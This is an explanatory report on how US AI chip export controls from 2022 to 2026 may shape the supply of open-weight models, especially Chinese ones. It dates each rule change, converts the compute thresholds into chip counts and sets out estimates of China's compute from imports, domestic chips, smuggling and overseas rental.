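# Do chip exports shape the global supply of open-weight frontier AI models?

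## Open-weight models, AI chips and the claim to be tested

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest ones now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits these companies' access to the best hardware. Researchers and officials disagree about whether the restriction has held open-weight models back, encouraged Chinese companies to publish more of them, or made little difference.

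### What a developer publishes

Training a language model means feeding it huge amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the model's numbers, called weights or parameters, until it predicts the text well. Kimi K3, which Moonshot unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model.

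Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that anyone who has a model's weights can run it outside the developer's own services, adapt it to new uses and keep control of the data it handles. Users usually adapt a model by fine-tuning it, which is a short extra round of training on their own examples.

An open-weight model is free to download but can be expensive to run. Stored at one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill 2,800 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 35 of them just to hold the weights. Some Chinese developers also publish models of about 1 billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a phone.

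People often call all of these models open source, but this overstates what the developers have released. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the weights, the full code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build something substantially equivalent. Few developers release that much. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) have proposed four grades of openness. The top two are open source, with or without the complete training data. The third is "open weights", where the developer releases the weights and the code to run them under an unrestricted licence. The lowest is "weights available", where the licence limits what people may do. Kimi K3 seems to belong in the lowest grade. Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Bresnick (2026) report in *Data centers full of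 U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that companies serving it must negotiate with Moonshot once their sales pass $20 million a year. People commonly use "open-weight" for both lower grades. This wider sense suits a question about supply, since people can still run a model on their own machines when its licence has conditions.

Once that has happened, the developer cannot take the model back, whereas it can withdraw a closed model. On June 12, 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer of an open-weight model can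 delete its own download page or release a safer version, but existing copies keep working, and their owners can pass them on. A change in chip rules can therefore affect only the models that developers have yet to release.

### Why every stage needs chips

Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The total used to train a model is its training compute. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, or H100e. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI calculates this by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiplying by the number of chips. An 8-bit operation works on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a format that the major labs now use widely. The H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion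 such operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The H20 is a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to fit under the American export limits. The rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Epoch AI cites a TPP of 2,368 for the H20. Dividing by 8 gives 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and dividing that by 1,979 gives about 0.15 H100e. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped roughly 1 million H20s in 2024, or about 150,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone had about 386,000 H100e at the end of that year. Epoch calls H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. Among other things, it leaves out memory, which matters a good deal when a chip is running a large model.

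H100e measures an amount of hardware, while training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. A thousand H100s running at peak speed for 58 days would perform about 10²⁵ operations. In practice, chips run well below their peak, so a training run of that size takes longer or needs more chips.

A model's final training run uses only part of the compute needed to develop it. Developers first test designs, data mixtures and training methods, and Epoch estimates that such work took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Inference, which is running a trained model to answer requests, took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. A developer can have enough chips to train an excellent model but too few to serve it. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

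### From a shipped chip to a downloaded model

Chip controls affect the supply of open-weight models through a series of steps. Chips reach a country, and developers there obtain compute. They use it to train a capable model, then decide whether to publish the weights for other people to use. US rules act mainly at the start of this process, and their effect can weaken or reverse at any later step.

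Chinese companies also make AI chips, but Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick write that China cannot produce enough advanced ones to satisfy its own companies. A shortage inside the country does not determine which chips its developers can use, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that owners rent out many of these machines remotely, so a machine's location does not settle who uses it. Chinese companies used chips abroad in this way, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule against it until November 2026.

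The same amount of compute does not always produce the same capability either. Chinese developers have relied heavily on the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each piece of text it processes. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion at a time. Meinhardt and colleagues link this emphasis on efficiency to the chip shortage. If they are right, the export controls have prompted some of the work that makes them less effective.

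The decision to publish a model's weights is a separate matter. Baidu's chief executive was among the strongest Chinese advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute the change to competition from other open models.

Inference, the last step in the chain, again requires chips, but they don't have to be in China. At least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. A Chinese developer with too little hardware to serve users worldwide can therefore reach them through other companies' data centres, most of which run mainly on American-designed chips.

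### Three meanings of supply

"Supply" can mean how many open-weight models developers publish, how capable the best ones are, or which countries the models come from. Writers on chip controls switch between these meanings, and a result for one may not hold for another.

The number of open-weight models depends heavily on what counts as a model. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce a December 2025 ranking of the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models, based on votes by users comparing answers. DeepSeek takes seven places, and its V3.1 appears twice, with and without a "thinking" mode. Counting developers would give a very different result from counting entries.

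The capability of open-weight models is usually measured by how far they trail the best closed models. In the first part of 2026, the most capable open-weight models trailed by about four months on average, but by six to seven months on cyber tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In that December ranking, 22 releases from five Chinese labs placed above the best American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Some models are hard to assign to one country, though. Singapore's national AI programme chose to build its flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen3, so its model could reasonably count under either country.

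These measures can move in opposite directions. If a chip shortage made every Chinese model somewhat weaker and also led more Chinese companies to publish their weights, the number of open-weight models would rise while the best one available got worse.

### Four rival answers

The argument behind the controls is that less compute means weaker or later models, including open ones. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that the restrictions have constrained Chinese labs' compute and that the labs "talk about it all the time". If the argument is right, Chinese open-weight releases should fall further behind the best closed models after the rules tighten, with a lag while labs use up old chips, and recover when the rules loosen. Releases from developers elsewhere should not follow this pattern. But Chinese models have stayed close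 to the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with this view. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a US congressional advisory body, credits China's open ecosystem with keeping its labs there despite the constraints.

Chan also makes nearly the opposite case, that controls push developers towards openness. A company that cannot serve all its users can publish its weights and let others run the model on computing capacity they have paid for. He thinks the restrictions make openness more attractive to Chinese companies but do not fully explain it. On this account, the companies with the worst shortages of inference chips should publish most readily, and should start holding back their best models once they have chips to spare. Alibaba is hard to reconcile with this, because it is China's leading cloud provider, has a lot of hardware by Chinese standards, and publishes more widely than almost anyone.

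Other explanations focus on market position and state policy rather than chips. Newcomers with few customers have little to lose by giving a model away and may gain users for their paid services. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The Chinese government also has reasons to support open models. Its 2017 AI plan championed open source five years before the chip controls, and Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, treat open models as a means by which China hopes to gain influence abroad. If these explanations are right, a company's openness should depend on its market rank in any country, and a policy change in Beijing should affect Chinese releases even if chip access stays the same. Such a change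 is possible, since Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government has not yet settled how to balance openness against control. But state policy cannot be the only explanation, because DeepSeek appears to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and Baidu stayed closed for years under the same government.

Finally, controls might change which countries supply open-weight models without changing the world's total. Users who want an open model will take the best one available, so if one country's developers drop out, another's may fill the gap. Just Security published a version of this argument about a different policy, warning that shutting down American open-weight development would redirect the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. Applied to chips, the argument is that a fall in Chinese releases should bring a matching rise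 elsewhere. There is some evidence against this. After DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, American policy became more favorable to open weights, and that August OpenAI published its first open-weight language models in nearly six years. Chinese releases seem to have encouraged American ones in this case, whereas substitution would have reduced them.

More than one of these answers can be right. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) surveys five explanations for Chinese openness and describes them as "not mutually exclusive". Export controls could both weaken Chinese models and make their developers more eager to publish them. The dispute would then be over which effect is larger.

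### What would have happened otherwise

Choosing between the answers requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what developers would have released if the United States had never restricted the chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese developers published 10 strong models in the year before the rules tightened and 20 in the year after. These counts fit three different conclusions. If developers would have published 20 anyway, the controls had no effect. If they would have published 30, the controls cut the supply by a third, and if they would have published 12, the controls added eight models.

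The United States imposed its chip export controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Chinese companies then rushed to build their own language models, many of them starting from Llama, whose weights Meta released in 2023. A simple comparison of the years before and after October 2022 would therefore mix the effect of the controls with the effects of ChatGPT and Llama. It is more promising to follow the same developers across later rule changes, or to compare Chinese developers with similar companies in countries with easier access to chips.

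Revenue and state policy are rival explanations, but their effects are hard to separate from those of chip supply. Chinese firms' small revenue may reflect chip shortages as well as market position, because a company that turns away subscribers for lack of chips earns less. Beijing presents its support for open models in implicit contrast to American export controls, so that policy may partly be a response to them. An analyst who holds revenue and policy constant to isolate the effect of chips may therefore remove part of that effect.

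Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found little public information on what hardware each developer trains on, so for many open-weight models, outsiders cannot be certain whether the developer used controlled chips.

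## Dating the changes in chip access, October 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the chip rules, often announces a rule days or weeks before it takes legal effect. Deliveries can change on a different date, or not at all. Anyone looking for an effect on open-weight models needs to know when deliveries changed.

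| Announced | In force | Change | Did deliveries change at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | October 21, 2022 | Licence needed to send chips of the A100 and H100 class to China | Yes, but Nvidia soon sold substitutes |
| October 17, 2023 | November 17, 2023; earlier for Nvidia | Same requirement for the A800 and H800, and for Chinese-owned buyers abroad | Yes |
| December 2, 2024 | December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools | No |
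| January 13, 2025 | Never enforced | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide chip licensing and a control on closed weights | No |
| April 9, 2025 | Same day | Licence needed for the H20 | Yes |
| July 2025 | August 2025 | US licences for some H20 sales | Barely |
| December 8, 2025 | January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200, with a 25% charge | Barely |
| November 16, 2026 | November 19, 2026 | Licence needed for large overseas rentals to Chinese companies, and for chips sent to five more countries | Existing rentals have until February 2027 |

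### The H800 and the rule that ended it

Access first changed in late August 2022, before any rule was published, when the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China and Russia. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. BIS released its general rule on October 7, and the chip provisions took force two weeks later, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. Dating the restrictions on Nvidia's top chips from when those provisions took force therefore places their start almost two months late.

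The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Link speed matters in training because thousands of chips have to keep passing results to each other. Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the links. Its H800 moved data at 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the H100, but did the low-precision arithmetic used in AI just as fast, so it counts as one H100e. Chinese buyers lost some efficiency in large clusters but almost no raw compute.

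The Bureau of Industry and Security closed this route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed test. Any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more needed a licence, as did some slower chips with high performance for their size. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, 2023, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the requirement already applied to its A100, A800, H100 and H800. New sales stopped at once. Chinese companies kept the H800s they had, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them and published it in December 2024, 14 months after those sales stopped.

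Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 is just under a 2,400 threshold in the 2023 rule. The H20 is much slower than the H100 but has more memory (96 gigabytes), so the 2023 rule probably hurt Chinese companies' training more than their inference.

### Rules that left Nvidia's sales to China alone

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) targeted the inputs for China's own AI chips. It added controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. Chinese companies could still buy the H20, so any effect had to come through the output of Chinese chipmakers. That effect would have no sharp starting date because the chipmakers could use stored memory first.

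Under a rule of January 16, 2025, BIS presumes that an advanced chip leaving a foundry (a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs) is a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to have AI chips made abroad by understating what they are for.

The AI Diffusion Rule, published a day earlier, was much broader. It sorted countries into three tiers and gave each country in the middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. It also created the first US export control on model weights, under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* limits this control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI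 models", with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Anyone could still publish weights. BIS also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so better open models would have reduced the number of closed models under control.

None of this took effect in practice. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which remained formally in place for another 18 months. An analyst who codes January 2025 as a tightening is measuring, at most, how companies acted during the four months when they expected tighter controls.

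### The H20 and H200: licences without deliveries

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, effective immediately. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments.

The government reversed itself in July, when it told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and it issued some in August, but sales did not recover. In its annual report of February 2026, Nvidia put its H20 revenue under those licences at about $60 million, less than 1% of the $7.1 billion it would have sold in the April quarter alone without the new requirement. The July reversal should therefore have almost no visible effect in the data.

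The H200 followed the same course. It matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, so it is far better than the H20. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into its rules on January 15, 2026, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It also capped the volume at 50% and required checks on customers. The government collects the 25% as an import tariff, because every H200 must pass through the United States for inspection on its way to China.

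The first licence came in February 2026 and covered small amounts. In its report for the quarter ending July 26, Nvidia (2026) said it had made only a fraction of the permitted shipments because the Chinese government had restricted the sales. Those shipments brought in less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue. In November, Nvidia left Chinese data-centre compute out of its sales forecast, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing.

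China's limits are harder to date than the American ones. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31, 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, two weeks after Washington agreed to allow the chip's export again. Nvidia's 2026 report gives neither a date nor a legal basis for China's restriction on the H200, so analysts can only place it between the first US licence in February and the end of July.

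Washington loosened the controls in 2025 and again in 2026, but few chips arrived either time, which makes it harder to test whether Chinese models recover when the controls loosen. If the models failed to catch up, that would not show that the controls had no effect. From mid-2025 on, Beijing also caused part of the shortage of Nvidia chips in China, so a study that attributes the whole shortage to US policy will overstate that policy's effect.

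### The guidance of May 31, 2026

On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance on an existing licence requirement for buyers whose parent companies are in China, including their subsidiaries abroad. Some chronologies include this date, but it should not be listed as a new restriction. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) describes the requirement as one "first introduced on November 17, 2023". By then, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore had needed a licence for an H100 for two and a half years.

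The confusion came from the Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 moved the license requirement for the most advanced chips to a different part of the regulations, within a new worldwide licensing system. When BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce that system, some exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS clarified in the guidance that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity.

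The law therefore changed in November 2023. The guidance may still have had some effect if exporters had been using the ambiguity to sell chips. But BIS also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had, so the guidance took no existing compute away.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The 2023 licence requirement covered shipping chips but not renting them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the controls did not stop a data centre from giving remote access to customers in countries that could not import the chips. A Chinese developer that needed a licence to buy H100s for its Malaysian subsidiary could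 rent them from a Malaysian owner without one.

BIS changed this with an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. The text follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", which matters when searching it. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case. The control also covers chips already abroad, so an owner that starts renting compute to these companies above the threshold needs a licence even if it had no part in the original export.

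The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the rule by splitting a training cluster between two connected buildings. The firm also calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so some rentals before November 2026 may not have been clearly lawful.

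Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops, is exempt. This is a practical problem for BIS because a company that runs a large recommender system may also train language models on the same kind of chip.

Under the rule, data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Counted from November 19, the period ends on February 17, 2027. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly describes it as a period for companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. A fall in Chinese model releases in late November or December 2026 would come too early to have been caused by the rule ending existing rentals.

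The rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers more likely than most countries to pass chips on to forbidden buyers. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption covers only this requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than the threshold to Chinese customers still comes under the data-centre control.

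The rule also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, the only American export control written specifically for model weights. BIS notes in the text that it never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the control on weights never restricted anyone. It would not have applied to open weights even if BIS had enforced it.

### Converting the threshold into chips

The full formula for TPP is:

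TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

A multiply-accumulate step is one multiplication followed by one addition, and the factor of 2 counts both. Nvidia usually counts the two operations separately in its specifications, so a calculation that starts from a quoted speed doesn't need the factor of 2.

The H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. Using the 8-bit speed gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and the difference is only rounding. The Diffusion Rule's quota offers an independent check, because 790 million TPP spread over 50,000 chips comes to 15,800 each. The threshold is then:

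12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The standard version of the newer B200 performs 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 36,000, which lowers the threshold to 333 chips. Nvidia also sells a faster version in racks of 72, with a TPP of 40,000 per chip, or 2.88 million per rack. At most four of these racks fit under the threshold.

The easiest mistake is to use the speed Nvidia advertises, which often assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros and is therefore doubled on paper. The export rules count speed without this shortcut. Using the advertised 8-bit figure for the B200 gives a TPP of 72,000 and a threshold of 167 chips, which is half the correct number of chips.

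A capacity of 12,000,000 TPP is small for training. It equals 1.5 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations a second, so a run of 10²⁵ operations would take 77 days at peak speed and about 230 days at a more realistic third of the peak. A developer that stays below the threshold at one site will struggle to train a frontier model there.

Inference is easier than training to split across data centres. The 758 H100s could hold the weights of 21 copies of Kimi K3, at 35 chips each, though with little memory left for handling requests. A Chinese company could rent that many chips in each of several unconnected data centres and stay within the threshold. The wording also doesn't cover a foreign host that downloads a Chinese model and serves it to its own customers, since no Chinese company receives the compute.

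### Buying early and getting around the rules

Chips last for years, so a buyer who expects a ban can stock up. Sales may then rise just before a rule and fall sharply after it, while the compute in use hardly changes. There is a hint of this pattern in Nvidia's H20 figures. Between January 27 and April 8, 2025, Nvidia sold about $64 million of H20s a day. The $2.5 billion it could not ship over the remaining 19 days of the quarter is about $132 million a day, roughly twice the earlier rate. Buyers may have been rushing to beat a ban. They may also have wanted more chips after DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese AI services popular, or Nvidia may have scheduled more deliveries for the end of the quarter. Sales data alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

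Developers cannot stockpile rented compute, so the November 2026 rule should affect them more suddenly than a ban on sales would. They could still move a training run into the 90 days before the deadline, and they could publish weights finished by then at any time. They have also had plenty of warning, since a bill to bring remote access under the export controls was introduced in 2025 and has passed the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

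Some chips reach China through evasion of the export controls, so a fall in official sales overstates the loss of access. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also openly rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024, and Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. If the suspicions are right, Nvidia's decision reduced Chinese access to chips without any rule change, and a chronology based only on BIS rules would miss it.

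## Counting the compute a country's developers can use

Nvidia's reported sales to China leave out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies make, and chips that those companies rent abroad. To find out how much compute Chinese developers can use, an analyst has to estimate each source separately and add them up. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, does this for chips acquired up to roughly the end of 2025.

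| Channel | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports, analysts' shipment counts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Indictments, reporters' interviews with sellers |
| Overseas rental | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | News reports, tender documents |

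The total is about 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Overseas rental is the largest channel and has the weakest evidence.

### Legal imports

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells to China, so Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue from each chip model by an estimated price. Nvidia earned nearly $18 billion from the H20 before the April 2025 ban. At about $12,000 a chip, that is about 1.5 million H20s. Each H20 counts as 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e), so the total is about 220,000 H100e. An average price of $10,000 would imply 270,000 H100e, and $15,000 would imply 180,000.

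ChinaTalk adds about 62,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) from A100s bought before October 2022, 38,000 from A800s, 116,000 from H800s and 22,000 from AMD chips. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. Chinese companies bought about 13 times as many H20s as H800s but got less than twice the compute from them, so counting chips alone would be very misleading.

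Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which is often a server assembler. According to Epoch AI, the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later.

### Smuggled chips

The most detailed estimate of smuggling, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made a diversion estimate from cases in which chips left legitimate supply chains, and a resale estimate from the dealers who sell banned chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should be about the same.

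For diversion, Epoch collected 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of the US server maker Supermicro, accused of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed, chips apparently missing from its data centres | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | 19,000 | 18,000 |
| Epoch's total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

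The rows don't add up exactly because Epoch rounds the larger cases. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the H100e, and both estimates are uncertain. Prosecutors say that most of the Supermicro servers went to China, but the indictment specifies an amount for only $510 million of them, so Epoch assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth arrived. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch allows for anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 to have reached China.

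Epoch then adjusts for errors in the allegations and for undetected smuggling. It assumes that 80% of what the sources allege is accurate. It also assumes that a median of 25% of diversion has come to light, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote in the same report gives the top of the range as 60%. Epoch drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose the 25%. It argues that investigators should detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

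A rough hand calculation reproduces the result. Three quarters of the Supermicro total, half of Megaspeed's and all of the smaller cases come to about 191,000 H100e. Taking off a fifth for inaccurate allegations leaves 153,000. If investigators and reporters have found a quarter of all diversion, the true total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000. If they have found 80% of it, the total is 191,000, and if they have found 10%, it is 1.5 million.

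Epoch's own calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and computes the total. The median total is about 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Changing only the detection rate in the hand calculation gives nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that guess.

The resale method multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. A few large vendors can account for most of the total. The *Financial Times* reported that one vendor sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months during the H20 ban, and Epoch raises its upper limit per vendor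 for that period to 40,000 chips a year. Epoch also assumes that reporters could have noticed the sellers of about 82% of smuggled chips, and scales up the total to include the rest. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale figure because both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and averaging draws from them raises the median, as Epoch notes. Averaging also produces a narrower interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, than either method gives alone. That is reasonable if the two methods make unrelated errors, but five of the 12 cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

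Epoch's figure is higher than the earlier ones:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The 2024 estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled, with a 90% range of about 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch mostly disagrees with the others about which chips were smuggled. It thinks H100s and H200s made up a larger share in 2024 than the others do, and that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

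The three estimates are similar, but they are not independent, so their agreement is less reassuring. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS model, and Epoch's resale method follows it closely. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro case became public. Its cumulative total of 452,000 is slightly too high because it counts all 140,000 of the CNAS chips as H100s. About a third were slower A100s, so the total should be nearer 415,000.

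Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on vendor counts. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. The $3.2 billion difference is equivalent to about 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, or about 90,000 if Chinese customs recorded black-market prices, which can be twice as high.

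Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and some of the servers may have held no AI chips. The gap also probably includes chips from the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases, so adding it to the 660,000 would count them twice. It still supports the lower part of Epoch's range, since a single route could account for around 100,000 H100e or more. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume.

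Epoch also splits its totals into quarters, but for 2024 it does so by spreading the annual figure in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production a quarter earlier. That quarterly pattern is therefore an assumption, and finding that model releases follow it would not be evidence about smuggling.

### Chinese chips and the memory shortage

Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese designers. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip unit comes next with about 70,000 H100e, followed by Cambricon with 44,000.

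Many of these chips were designed in China but made elsewhere. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million of its processor dies from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, in violation of the export controls (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*). A die is a single piece of silicon, and the 910C contains two. Much of the memory came from South Korea.

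High-bandwidth memory (HBM) now limits Huawei. An AI chip needs a logic die to do the arithmetic and HBM to supply it with data. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies and connecting them to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. A language model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, so a fast processor with slow memory is idle much of the time.

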